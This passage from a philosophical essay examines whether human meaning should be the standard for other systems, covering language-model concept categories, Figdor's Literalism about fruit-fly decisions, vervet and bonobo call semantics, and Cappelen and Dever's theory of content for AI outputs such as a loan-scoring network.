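*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × *D*

*I*(*X*; *C*) measures complexity as the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is. With eight items, a single category provides 0 bits, four categories of two provide 2 bits, and eight categories of one provide 3 bits. *D* measures how much the members of a category differ, as the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. The weight *β* was 1.

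The groups formed from the models' vectors always had a lower total penalty than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information heavily, while people keep categories that are less efficient but richer in meaning.

This conclusion seems too strong. The k-means algorithm is designed to find groups with small squared distances to the centre, and *D* gives better scores to groups with this same property. Nobody designed the human categories to have it, so the algorithm's groups had a large advantage whatever the models had learned.

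The typicality result is more interesting, but it is weak evidence about content. Someone who thought penguins were as typical as robins would have an odd idea of birds, but could still mean *bird* by "bird". If they consistently counted penguins as fish, we might suspect that their word had a different content.

The gap may also be partly due to the method. The distance between two vectors is only one measure of typicality, and a model that does badly on it might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical. Treating the gap as a lack of competence could therefore be a case of auxiliary oversight.

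Matching human judgements on these tests doesn't seem to be a good sign of understanding either. Word2Vec and GloVe, from 2013 and 2014, only give each word a fixed vector and can't answer a question or follow a story. Yet they matched the human categories about as well as modern language models did at their best, and they did better than most of them on typicality. If these tests measured understanding, Word2Vec would understand the word "bird" better than a model that can explain why penguins don't fly. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's efficiency and its score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

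They call the inefficiency of human concepts essential for *human-like* understanding, which is a narrower claim than that language models understand nothing.

### Do fruit flies make decisions?

If humans don't set the standard, mental words might apply much more widely than we thought. Scientists now write in research journals that plants make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. In *1. The Problem*, Carrie Figdor defends *Literalism*, the view that these words refer to the same capacities in these organisms and cells as in people. She sets out the view at length in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Literalism concerns how to interpret the scientists' statements, so it could be correct even if the statements were false.

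Figdor thinks, much as Putnam did about "water", that science rather than appearance determines what mental words apply to. In her view, mathematical models are becoming the standard for these words, as atomic number is for gold.

One of Figdor's main examples is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain how people choose between two options. In this model, evidence builds up with random ups and downs until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. If the options are hard to tell apart, the evidence builds up slowly, so people take longer and make more mistakes. In 2014, DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to choose between two strengths of an odour and found that the same model predicted the flies' choices. Figdor infers that "decision" refers to the same kind of process in flies and in people.

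She supports this by arguing against the alternatives. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, sets out three that she rejects.

Statements such as "a neuron decides" might be nonsense. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that they break the rules for using the word "decide", because it applies to whole people and not to their parts. Figdor answers that the rules have changed because scientists now have new evidence about when the word applies.

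Figdor argues that the usual tests for metaphor don't clearly show whether the statements are metaphors unless we assume that the words have a specifically human core meaning, which is the point in dispute. The phrase "selfish gene" is presumably a metaphor, but it comes from popular science, and she is concerned only with what scientists write for one another.

Finally, the scientists might be using the words in a technical sense. In one version of this view, "decide" refers to mere behaviour in a fly and to a mental process in a person. In another, "decide" refers to a weaker form of the human capacity when applied to a fly. Figdor objects to the first version because nobody has given a principled reason for treating people differently from flies. She compares the second to saying that a mantis shrimp's vision is inferior to ours, not just different.

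### Objections to Literalism

Figdor argues, in part, that one explanation for both flies and people is simpler than two. García Rodríguez replies with a story in which mindless automata live among human beings and behave just like them, until only one human being is left. Unaware of this, the last human wrongly concludes that everyone else probably has a mind, because that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour. García Rodríguez concludes that Figdor's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If we already accept that flies make decisions, we can use the drift-diffusion model to explain how they make them, but we can't use it to establish whether they do. Figdor herself writes that the experiment "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions".

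The story alone isn't a strong objection. The survivor's conclusion was false, but it may still have been the reasonable one. If simplicity were no reason to believe an explanation, it would be hard to justify our belief that other people have minds.

Figdor responds that her main argument is based on scientific practice. Scientists who extend a model to flies assume that flies are doing something cognitive, and she thinks we can't criticise them for this, because it is part of extending a model. García Rodríguez, in *Reply to Figdor* (2020), answers that he isn't criticising the scientists. He argues that they can do their work without establishing that mental words apply to flies, but Figdor has to establish it, so she can't simply adopt their assumption.

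In *Why I am not a Literalist*, Zoe Drayson (2020) notes that equations for the flow of liquids can also predict the flow of traffic, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. The drift-diffusion model shows that the difficulty of a choice affects speed and accuracy similarly in flies and people. Other models of human decisions include identifying a goal and retrieving options from long-term memory, but nobody has successfully applied those models to flies.

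Figdor thinks such models take humans as their standard. But, as Drayson replies, psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for humans as well. Figdor also grants that if the model happened to fit a body of water, we would probably have good scientific reasons to deny that the water made decisions. We would then need something besides the model to explain why flies are different. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for Literalism.

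García Rodríguez also thinks that Figdor's list of alternatives is incomplete, because mental words might work by family resemblance, as Wittgenstein thought "game" does. People would then be typical decision-makers and flies atypical ones. Figdor accepts this account but suspects that calling flies atypical is another way of saying that they have a weakened form of what people have. García Rodríguez answers that a cucumber is an atypical fruit, since we don't eat it for dessert, but is just as much a fruit as an apple.

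In *What do plants and bacteria want?*, Edouard Machery (2020) argues instead that most of these uses merely extend senses the words already had, which may be behavioural. For example, someone who says that ants prefer sugar to salt may mean only that the ants go to the sugar.

In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor argues that Literalism is compatible with behavioural readings in general, as long as they apply to people too. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), she responds to Machery and Drayson and concludes that their criticisms leave Literalism stronger.

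The general answer works against someone who has one sense of "prefer" for people and another for everything else, but it works less well against Machery, because both senses can apply to people. A shopkeeper who says that customers prefer Saturdays may mean only that more of them come in then, whereas a friend who prefers Saturdays has an attitude towards them. If biologists use "prefer" as the shopkeeper does, they are speaking literally about something people also do, but they aren't attributing an attitude to a neuron. Similarly, a biologist could use "means" in Grice's natural sense to say that a chemical means food to a cell, without implying that the cell could misinterpret it.

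### Whether a mental word carries moral weight

According to Figdor, even if neurons literally have preferences, it doesn't follow, at least in the short term, that we should take those preferences into account. Something has moral status if we ought to consider it for its own sake, and that status might depend on specifically human features of a capacity rather than on what people share with neurons. In the long term, she expects Literalism to weaken the assumption that human beings come first, and she welcomes this.

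Joulia Smortchkova, in a review of *Pieces of Mind*, finds the short-term answer too weak. Literalism alone is about what words refer to, and it might change nothing in ethics. But Figdor also holds that mental capacities really exist well beyond human beings, and Smortchkova thinks this strengthens the case for extending moral status straight away.

Whether a human standard is a mistake probably depends on the capacity. Eric Schwitzgebel, who is sympathetic to Figdor's view, argues in *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds* (2019) that mental capacities don't have to occur together. Something could have memories or preferences without having any feelings. If a neuron prefers one stimulus only in the sense that it fires more in response, we have no reason to think the neuron is worse off when it gets a different one. The word "prefers" would then apply literally but carry no moral weight,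 because nothing would matter to the neuron. Finding that an animal can suffer would matter much more, even if the animal could hardly be said to decide anything.

Many philosophers base the highest moral status on cognitive abilities and not just on the ability to feel pain. In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, Figdor criticises the view that all human beings rank above all other animals because of our supposedly superior cognition. She argues that discoveries of advanced cognition in many other species undermine this ranking, and that the reasoning behind it resembles common excuses for discrimination among people. In *Non-Anthropocentric Psychology and the Grounds of Moral Status*, she also asks whether moral status should depend on cognition at all. If it shouldn't, we could discover that fruit flies make decisions in exactly the same sense as we do and still not know whether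 we owe them anything.

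## Animal signals and the model of the human word

A biologist who says that a chemical means food to a cell can rely on Grice's natural sense of "means". Many researchers who study monkeys have wanted more than this and have looked in animal calls for something like a human word. Rendall (2021) recounts in *Aping Language* how a 1980 study of vervet monkeys inspired many researchers to look for semantics in animal signals, and later for syntax. Their work shows fairly well what a science gains and loses by taking the human word as its model.

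### The vervet experiment

Vervets in East Africa have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler found that recordings of leopard calls sent the monkeys into trees, eagle calls made them look up, and snake calls made them look down. These reactions suit the predators. Eagles hunt well in trees, for example, so a monkey that climbed one at every alarm would sometimes put itself in more danger.

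Textbooks present the result as neater than it was. Wheeler and Fischer (2012) point out in *Functionally referential signals* that the monkeys' responses varied a lot in the original data.

Vervets seem to give the leopard call whether the leopard poses a great risk or a small one. This is hard to explain if, as a sceptic could suppose, the calls express only how frightened the caller is. The sceptic's account fits some rodents better, since they have one alarm for urgent danger and another for mild danger, whichever predator is near.

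Adult vervets called mainly to leopards, martial eagles and pythons, while infants gave eagle calls to many kinds of birds and snake calls to various snakelike objects. An infant may give the eagle call to a falling leaf, but not to a warthog. Wheeler and Fischer infer that young vervets don't have to learn which call goes with things in the air, only which of those things are dangerous. Infants have more to learn as listeners. When they hear an eagle call, they sometimes wrongly run up a tree, and they are more likely to react properly if they watch the adults.

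### Functional reference

Seyfarth and colleagues at first described the calls as symbolic, because nothing in the sound of the leopard call seems to resemble a leopard. But symbols depend on convention, and monkeys seem to be born with their calls. In the early 1990s, Peter Marler, Chris Evans and colleagues therefore proposed a more cautious term, *functionally referential*, for signals that work much as words do, whatever is going on in the animals' minds. Such a signal meets two criteria:

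- *Specific production*: animals give the signal only in one kind of circumstance, such as when they have seen an eagle.
- *Response without other cues*: animals that hear the signal respond suitably even when there is no eagle to see or hear.

Researchers can check specific production by watching callers and the response by playing recordings. They have since found food, social and alarm calls that meet one or both criteria in many primates, birds and other mammals. However, Snowdon, looking back on the vervet papers after forty years, notes that clear predator-specific alarms have been hard to find in more than a few other species.

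An animal could meet both criteria just by reacting to the sound of a call. Klaus Zuberbühler and colleagues tested whether monkeys do more than this, using the fact that they lose interest in a call they hear repeatedly. When the researchers switched to a call that sounded different, the monkeys stayed uninterested only if it was associated with the same predator as the old one. This is good evidence that the monkeys connect both calls with a predator and don't just respond to the sound.

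### The case for dropping the term

Wheeler and Fischer argue that functional reference was once a useful idea but has become a distraction. Part of their case is that other primates can't choose which call to give, although they have some control over when they start calling. They appear to lack the direct connection that humans have between the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement and the nerve cells that work the larynx. Nobody has found a population of vervets that uses the eagle call for leopards. In Wheeler and Fischer's view, a listener therefore learns about a leopard from the vervets' leopard call in the same way as from the leopard's growl or the crunch of dry leaves under its foot.

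Wheeler and Fischer call this natural meaning, after Grice, but their notion is weaker than his. For Grice, spots don't mean measles unless the patient has measles. On Wheeler and Fischer's account, a call means a leopard if it makes it likely that a leopard is present, so it can mean a leopard even when there isn't one.

The rest of their case is about listeners, and I find it more persuasive. Baboons scream in many situations, from squabbles over food to attacks on infants, so their screams do not meet the criterion of specific production. Yet Ryne Palombit and colleagues found that male baboons infer a great deal from them. A male responded more strongly to a recorded scream if it came from a female friend, but only while she had a dependent infant. He responded most strongly when the researchers added threat calls from a male that might kill the infant. The scream itself indicates only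 that the female is in distress, so the listener has to infer the danger to her infant from context.

If an eagle call always goes with eagles, listeners don't need context to interpret it. Wheeler and Fischer conclude that functionally referential calls are probably easier for listeners to interpret than vague ones, though researchers had singled out the referential calls as the closest thing to language. They recommend plain descriptions such as "predator-specific alarm calls", and more research on how context affects what listeners infer.

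Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and others doubt that we need to mention information or meaning to explain animal calls. After a young vervet has several times heard a startling noise and then seen an eagle, the noise alone frightens it. Conditioning of this kind could explain a simple reaction to an eagle call. Wheeler and Fischer think it is a less plausible explanation of the male baboons' behavior, because the baboons would have needed separate conditioning for each combination of friend, infant and attacker, and some of these are rare.

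### Replies to Wheeler and Fischer

Scarantino and Clay (2014), in *Contextually variable signals*, agree that context generally affects how animals respond, but deny that this is a reason to give up functional reference. They would redefine it to require that a response be suitable given the other cues available. A vervet on the ground that hears a leopard call may run up a tree, while one already in a tree may climb higher or look around. Both responses are suitable, so the call can still refer to leopards.

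Wheeler and Fischer (2015) replied that much of this analysis was insightful and largely consistent with their own. They disagreed on several points, but the dispute seems to be partly about whether to keep the word "reference".

Functional reference also leaves out the animal that makes the call. *Reference in human and nonhuman primate* raises this objection and proposes studying *signaller's reference*, an idea from the study of human conversation, using the calls that wild chimpanzees give when they travel. Both people and their words refer to things, and a science modelled only on the words will miss what the people do.

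### Which part of the word the researchers copied

The English word "leopard" doesn't meet the criterion of specific production. People use it in zoos, in lectures and on warning signs, and hardly ever because they have just seen a leopard. A functionally referential call is more like a shout of "Fire!" than like an ordinary noun, so starting from human words doesn't seem to have been the mistake.

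The meanings of ordinary words also depend on context. Amphaeris and colleagues give the example of "get", which means different things in "I will get a drink" and "I get what you're saying". Saddleback tamarins have an alarm call for predators on the ground that they also give when they confront a rival group. This second use makes the call more like "get", but it also means the call isn't functionally referential under the original definition. That definition therefore required an independence from context that human words mostly lack. Wheeler and Fischer's alternative also comes from linguistics, where the study of how context affects meaning is called *pragmatics*.

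The focus on words also had drawbacks. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food much more precisely than a vervet's call indicates anything. Biologists had known this since the 1940s but didn't think it especially relevant to language, partly because the form of the dance varies with the food's location and so isn't arbitrary, whereas most words are. It is reasonable to set the dance aside for that reason when studying how human language evolved, but not to deny that the dance has content.

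Researchers also excluded facts about the caller, such as its size or rank, from the things a call could refer to. But who is calling may matter to a listener as much as which predator is near. Wheeler and Fischer remark that a chuckle from James Bond means something different from an identical chuckle from Dr No.

These problems come from using the human word to define meaning. The word was still useful to biologists as a starting point, because it led them to play calls to wild animals and find out how much the animals could infer from them.

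### Three facets of a prairie dog's jump

Amphaeris and colleagues think biologists should say that some animal signals have meaning, instead of using the word "functional" to avoid saying so. They adapt a distinction that the philosopher J. L. Austin made about human speech. Someone at dinner who asks "Is there any salt?" utters words with a literal meaning, hints at a request and perhaps gets the salt. Amphaeris and colleagues treat the literal meaning, the implied request and the effect on the listener as three *facets* of meaning, and suggest how to study each in animals.

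| Facet | At dinner | Evidence to look for in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The words ask whether there is salt | What the signal goes with, and how its sounds or movements carry this |
| Interactant | The speaker wants the salt, and the hearer works this out | Taking turns, adjusting to an audience, using context to interpret the signal |
| Resultant | Someone passes the salt | A response that benefits the signaller and fits the signal |

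The main example is the black-tailed prairie dog, which leaps up and yips. Its neighbours do the same, and the display spreads through the group like a Mexican wave. The animal that began it stops once the others have responded, and often goes back to feeding. It seems to be checking whether its neighbours are alert.

The evidence for the resultant facet is good here, because the first animal stops when it gets a response. This method works best for requests. An animal that merely informs others may not be waiting for them to do anything, so researchers will find it harder to tell what the signal achieved. The evidence for the interactant facet is thinner, because behavior can spread through a group without being intended to communicate, as yawning does among people.

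Human language has no special authority in this framework. Amphaeris and colleagues regard it as one system in which all three facets clearly occur, and think concepts such as language and meaning have fuzzy boundaries. Although Austin's theory is about people, separating the facets lets a biologist report that an animal has one of them without claiming it has the others.

But Amphaeris and colleagues leave open whether a signal needs all three facets to have meaning, which a definition would have to settle. A flower's colour is associated with nectar, and a bee's response to it benefits the flower, so the colour seems to fit two of the three facets quite well. They could exclude it because they also hold that meaning requires concepts. Whether an animal's signal has meaning would then depend largely on whether the animal has concepts, which is hard to establish from behaviour.

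### Blond dancers, bad dancers and bonobos

More recent research has moved from single calls to combinations of calls. Human language is *compositional*, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Mélissa Berthet gives two examples in a summary of a talk, *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (2025). A blond dancer is both blond and a dancer, so we can add the two meanings together. Linguists call this *trivial* compositionality. In "bad dancer", "bad" describes how the person dances, not what kind of person they are, and this is *nontrivial* compositionality.

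Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported both kinds in wild bonobos. Their data contained 735 observations of calls from 30 animals. For each observation, they recorded which of 336 features were present, such as what the caller was doing, what it did next and how others behaved. The data included seven different single calls and 19 combinations of two calls made within two seconds of each other.

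They then used a statistical method, multiple correspondence analysis, to turn this table into a map. Calls that bonobos give in similar circumstances lie close together on the map, and each type of call has an average position. The researchers took the idea from linguists who infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs.

The researchers told ScienceAlert that a combination had to meet three conditions to count as compositional. Its parts had to differ in meaning, the whole had to differ in meaning from each part, and the meaning of the whole had to derive from those of the parts. Four combinations met these conditions, three of them nontrivially. For example, the researchers translate the high hoot as "pay attention to me", the low hoot as "I am excited", and the two together as "pay attention to me, I am in distress".

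The English translations of the calls are only a convenience. The study measures only the circumstances in which bonobos call, so its method doesn't depend on a bonobo understanding its calls as we understand the English sentences. Simon Townsend, one of the researchers, told NBC News, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that the researchers would never say bonobos have language.

In the New York Times (Zimmer, 2025), the neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis objected that compositionality also requires rules of syntax for building phrases and larger units. Townsend answered that pairing calls could have been a first step towards this. Bolhuis uses human syntax as the standard to meet, whereas Townsend sees it as a later development of something simpler.

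### What the method finds in random data

The statistics are a more serious problem. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) applied the bonobo method to 10,000 artificial datasets in which they had set every feature by a simulated coin toss. These datasets contained no real patterns, but the method still produced at least one significant result in 34.5% of them. The original data also had gaps where the observers had no information. When Wartel and colleagues kept those gaps and randomized everything else, the rate rose to 84.3%.

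One reason is that the analysis treats distances on the map as independent when they aren't. A call in an unusual place affects all its distances to other calls. The samples were also small, since each combination occurred only 5 to 18 times.

Wartel and colleagues also tested the real data by giving each type of call equal weight and measuring how much of the variation on the map was due to differences between types. It was about 12%. They then shuffled the labels 10,000 times, so that a record of a peep might count as a whistle, and redrew the map each time. In about 26% of the shuffled datasets, the types differed at least as much as in the real one (*p* = 0.2597), so the real differences could easily be due to chance.

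This removes most of the support for the bonobo result, but it doesn't show that bonobos lack compositionality. The new test covers all 26 call types and all 336 features at once, and many of those features may be irrelevant, so it could miss a real pattern in a few combinations. The test also fails to show that single calls go with particular circumstances, and it would be surprising if they didn't.

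### Rules, fixed phrases and separate calls

Even with perfect statistics, we would still need to know whether bonobos use a rule. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (Klinedinst, 2025) explains why this is easy to establish for people. Anyone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" will understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it, so they must have worked out its meaning rather than memorised it. Nobody has identified a rule that applies across the four bonobo combinations, and each could be a fixed phrase that the animals associate with its own circumstances.

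The Japanese tit, a small bird, has provided a better test. It has an alert call, which researchers write as ABC, and a recruitment call, D, which attracts other birds. When it gives ABC followed by D, its companions come and mob a predator. Linguists have at least three ways to describe this:

- The birds have a rule that combines "alert" and "recruit" into "mob".
- ABC-D is a single unit that means "mob", much as "kick the bucket" means "die".
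- The bird makes two separate statements, and its listeners respond to both. If there is danger and another bird wants company, mobbing may be the sensible thing to do.

Philippe Schlenker and colleagues suggested the two-statement account. It belongs to *formal semantics*, the study of meaning using exact rules, and it makes no claim about what the bird has in mind.

To test whether ABC-D is a single unit, Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues replaced D with the recruitment call of the willow tit, a related species that lives alongside Japanese tits. The birds presumably hadn't heard this combination before, but they responded much as they do to ABC-D, which suggests that they didn't just recognise a fixed phrase. Klinedinst isn't fully convinced, because European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of American chickadees that they have never met. The Japanese tits may similarly have recognised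 the willow tit's call without learning it. It would help to repeat the experiment with Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits.

Researchers have also compared the situations in which chimpanzees use calls alone and in pairs. If chimpanzees use a pair only in situations that suit both of its calls, the compositionality is trivial. If they use it in only some of the situations that suit one call, the other call may be modifying that one, as "bad" modifies "dancer". The two patterns are hard to tell apart because any situation that suits both calls also suits each one. Klinedinst reports that only one combination clearly fitted each pattern.

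*Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning in sooty mangabey vocal sequences*, a 2026 study of 1,751 utterances by this West African monkey, reports a possible effect of order. Females often gave grunts, twitters and the sequence grunt-twitter while feeding, but they gave twitter-grunt mostly during friendly behaviour towards infants. If this holds up, adding the two calls together can't explain it, because that would give the same result in either order. Twitter-grunt isn't clearly compositional either, and may be more like an idiom, since nothing about two feeding calls would lead us to expect a connection with infants.

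All these methods infer meaning from the circumstances in which animals call, but a sound can occur in particular circumstances without being a statement about them. A cough isn't a statement about an illness, yet a doctor could draw the same sort of map for coughs and sneezes, in which coughs go with some illnesses, sneezes with others, and the two together with a third group.

Experiments can also show what listeners learn from calls. For *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, Clay and Zuberbühler (2011) taught four captive bonobos to find kiwis in one place and apples, which they like less, in another. The researchers then played sequences of four calls that a familiar bonobo had given on finding one of these foods. The listeners searched more in the place that matched the calls, even though single calls are a poor guide to the quality of food. They had combined several calls to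 learn which food the caller had found, whether or not the caller meant to tell them.

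## Generalising theories of human meaning to other systems

When biologists called the vervets' alarms functionally referential, they started from how human words refer and left out the speaker's thoughts. Philosophers can do something similar with theories of why human words mean what they do, by keeping the part that explains how a sign gets its content and removing whatever is there only because the theorist was thinking about people.

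Cappelen and Dever (2024) call this *anthropocentric abstraction* in *Making AI Intelligible*, first published in 2021. According to Mahant's review, also titled *Making AI Intelligible*, the book starts from the premise that the outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the matching human sentences, and its question is what could give them those contents. It doesn't rely on the claim that chatbots have minds, which Cappelen and Dever defend in the later *Going Whole Hog*.

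When we adapt a theory of human meaning to machines, it is easy to remove too little of the theory or too much. If a machine has no intentions, Grice's unmodified theory can't give its outputs any content. Davidson thought, roughly, that a speaker's words mean whatever makes the best rational sense of what the speaker perceives and does. For a machine without senses or limbs, we could replace perception with inputs and action with outputs. But a pocket calculator also has inputs and outputs, and if we drop the requirement of rationality as well, the theory no longer favours one content over another. A restated theory should at least still give the right answers about people and rule out some contents for the machine.

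### A first use and a chain

The main example in the book starts from Kripke's account of names. Many philosophers had thought that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. But many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt really found the proof and Gödel stole it. He argued that when these people say "Gödel", they would still be talking about Gödel, and what they believe about him would be false.

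On Kripke's own account, a name starts with a *baptism*, in which somebody gives it to a person or thing. Other people pick up the name from the first users and pass it on. A speaker today refers to the person at the start of this causal chain, even if most of what the speaker believes about that person is wrong. Words for kinds, such as "gold", work in much the same way, except that they start with samples of the kind.

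This is a form of *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. It looks promising for machines because the speaker needs to know little. But two parts of the account seem to need a human mind. Somebody has to pick out a thing and decide to name it, and everyone who later learns the name has to intend to use it for the same thing.

### What "high risk" means on a bank's screen

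Suppose Lucie asks a bank for a loan. The bank's program, a neural network called SmartCredit, processes her records and prints "Lucie is high risk", and the bank turns her down. Nobody wrote a definition of "high risk" into SmartCredit, so it isn't obvious why the output should mean that she is unlikely to repay.

Even if we looked inside the network and found that its output depends heavily on how often applicants move house, it would be a mistake to conclude that "high risk" means *moves house often*. Similarly, a jeweller who recognises gold by its colour doesn't mean *yellow* by "gold".

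Without its human parts, Kripke's account goes roughly like this for SmartCredit:

1. Programmers collect the records of past borrowers and label each one by hand as high risk or low risk. These records tie the label to a property, as the first samples did for "gold". SmartCredit doesn't have to pick out or name anything.
2. During training, a procedure scores SmartCredit's outputs against the labels and adjusts the network to improve the score. Among people, the intention to use a word as others do preserves its reference. Here the scoring does that job, because it corrects the network when its use of the label departs from the programmers' use.
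3. SmartCredit applies the label to Lucie, whose record wasn't among the examples. The label has kept its content, so the output means that she is high risk.

The programmers will have mislabelled some borrowers, but this needn't change what the label means, just as a few lumps of fool's gold among the first samples wouldn't have made "gold" apply to fool's gold. But if they had labelled everyone from one poor district as high risk regardless of their records, it would be unclear whether the label was ever tied to risk. A defender of the account could reply that the programmers took the phrase "high risk" from ordinary English, so the chain starts long before the bank's records.

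Lucie needs separate treatment because SmartCredit first received her name when she applied. Cappelen and Dever use the theory of *mental files*, on which a person keeps a separate stock of information about each thing they think about. What a file is about depends on where its information comes from, not on who fits it best. If the bank has typed in the wrong salary, its file on Lucie is still about Lucie. If half the entries come from another customer with the same name, there may be no definite answer to whom the file is about, as when half of Kripke's sample of gold is some other metal.

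A label's meaning can also change. Suppose the bank retrains SmartCredit every year on data about which customers brought in the most money, but never changes the words on the screen. After ten years, "high risk" might mean something more like *unprofitable*. Human names can change in this way too. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding. So even for people, a name's first use and the chain of later uses leading back to it can't fully determine what it refers to. A theory must also explain when a long run of new uses outweighs the old ones.

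Cappelen and Dever discuss a rival view on which SmartCredit's outputs have no content and are only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. This view is coherent, but it changes what Lucie can complain about. If she would have repaid the loan, she can complain that the output was a poor indicator, but not that it was false. As with the infant vervets' false alarms, we can call the output a mistake only if it has non-natural meaning.

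Even if the restated account is right, it doesn't show that SmartCredit understands anything. The label gets its content from the programmers, and SmartCredit could carry that content without understanding it, as the photocopier carried Shakespeare's name.

### Why the chain matters

So far, the abstraction has relied on a judgment about which parts of Kripke's account are peculiar to people. To justify that judgment, Cappelen and Dever add a third level to the questions of semantics and metasemantics:

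- *Semantics*: What does "Aristotle" refer to? It refers to a certain Greek philosopher.
- *Metasemantics*: What makes it refer to him? He stands at the start of the chain that leads to our uses of the name.
- *Meta-metasemantics*: Why does the chain settle this, rather than the descriptions that speakers have in mind?

The chain may matter because we use names to collect and pass on information about distant things that we track imperfectly. A name does this better if it stays attached to one man while our beliefs about him change than if it switches to whoever fits those beliefs. If this is why the chain matters, we can drop the naming ceremony when we generalise the theory, but we must keep a connection that carries information about the right thing.

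Cappelen and Dever also adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who held roughly that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows the most. If someone stands in front of a tree and says "that's an oak", we take them to mean that tree, which they can know about, and not one in Peru that they have never seen. This doesn't obviously help with SmartCredit, which may not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever choose the theory of meaning that most increases the *interpreter's* knowledge. A loan officer who takes "high risk" to mean *likely to default* learns something from the screen, but would be right only by luck if they took it to mean *left-handed*.

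The obvious objection is that this principle is self-centred. The aim was to stop treating people as the standard for other systems, but the principle makes the meaning of a system's outputs depend on what people can learn from them. It also seems to apply too widely. Trees don't make statements, but we would learn a tree's age from its rings just as well if we treated them as the tree's statements.

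Their work suggests that AI systems may be less possessors of knowledge than tools for expanding ours. People built SmartCredit to answer a question they had, so it is reasonable to count the knowledge of those who use the answer. Their work also mentions the option of looking for a more general way of keeping track of evidence, of which human knowledge would be one kind and some state of the machine another.

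This is a good answer for SmartCredit, and it excludes the tree rings, since nobody designed trees to inform us. It doesn't cover vervets, whose calls didn't evolve for our benefit. But an interpreter needn't be human. The interpreter of a leopard call could be the vervet that hears it, and we could ask which content would make the call most informative to that monkey. The principle would then be less centred on people than it first appears, but we would have to say what a monkey knows.

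It is also unclear how to measure an increase in knowledge. If we take "high risk" to mean *belongs to the group for which SmartCredit prints "high risk"*, the output is always true and we learn something from it every time, but it isn't something we wanted to know. So the principle has to give some knowledge more weight than other knowledge, and the weights presumably depend on the interpreter's interests.

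### A rock that says it is snowing

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, explore the possibility that some systems are so different from us that no single theory of meaning covers both. A system has an *alien metasemantics* if what gives its signs their content is fundamentally different from what gives human signs theirs. For example, GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and the meaning of "snow is white" in its output could conceivably depend on how the archive's software extracts and stores text. Cappelen and Dever do not propose this as a theory of GPT-3.

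If we allow that other systems can get their meaning in a different way from people, it is hard to see where to stop. Alex says that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, follows no conventions and isn't part of any causal chain of uses. Alex replies that these are all theories about people, and that rocks get their content from the position of their quartz crystals. According to Alex, this rock's cluster at the upper left means that it's snowing.

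Cappelen and Dever find Alex unconvincing, and they think that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics must explain why it is about *content* at all. They use recessions as an analogy. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so people who barter and have no banks or jobs could have one without high interest rates or unemployment if their bartering collapsed. But a recession couldn't consist in everybody needing a haircut, because that isn't a slowdown in economic activity.

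We can treat the rock in the same way. Suppose that having content means having truth conditions, the circumstances in which something would be true. A theory of content then has to explain why the rock means that it's snowing and not that it's raining. For human words, part of the explanation could be that people respond differently to snow and rain. The position of the rock's crystals provides no such explanation, since it is the same in all weather.

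This reply depends on a shared idea of what content is. To show what we could do without one, they imagine an obscure AI system that helps guide the world economy. According to its designers, the simulated games it plays and the way stock markets react to it make its outputs stand for probability distributions over strategies in certain games. Among people, attributing content is useful partly because it lets us assess actions and changes of mind as reasonable or unreasonable. We can assess the economic system by how well it guides the economy and arranges itself to spot opportunities. The distributions may make the best sense of the system on those terms, which would be a reason to call them its contents.

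There is a much stronger case for attributing contents to the economic system than to the rock, but being able to assess how well the system does is not enough. We can also assess how well a kettle boils water, and nobody attributes contents to kettles. The distributions would have to help explain *why* the system does well when it does, and the story doesn't establish whether they do.

Cappelen and Dever accept that a system might be too alien even for this. In that case, they say, we can go up another level and ask why those features of content matter and not others. They see no limit in principle to the number of levels.

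In *AI and Alien Languages*, a chapter for the collection *Communicating with AI* (2026), Eklund sees a problem with these levels. If the facts at each level depend on facts at the next, the meaning of a single word depends on an endless series of further facts, which many philosophers consider impossible. Eklund suggests that we need only two sorts of theory. A general metasemantics would cover every expression of every possible language, and specific theories would cover particular languages. The specific theories would follow from the general one, just as a claim about one case follows from a claim about all cases. The principle about knowledge would then be a candidate for the general theory, not a rule from a higher level.

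This approach seems simpler and loses little. We can still say that the causal chain matters for human names because it helps us pass on information. The approach also makes it harder to defend a proposal like Alex's by calling it alien, since the general theory has to cover rocks too.

Eklund also doubts that we need AI to show that theories of human meaning are too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by chance and matches a human being molecule for molecule. If thoughts get their content from an evolutionary history, Swampman's thoughts have no content, which is hard to believe of something so similar to us. A sceptic about machines can say that we talk as if machines have contents only because it is convenient. This is harder to say about Swampman, although some defenders of evolutionary theories accept that its thoughts have no content.

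### Contents that we have no words for

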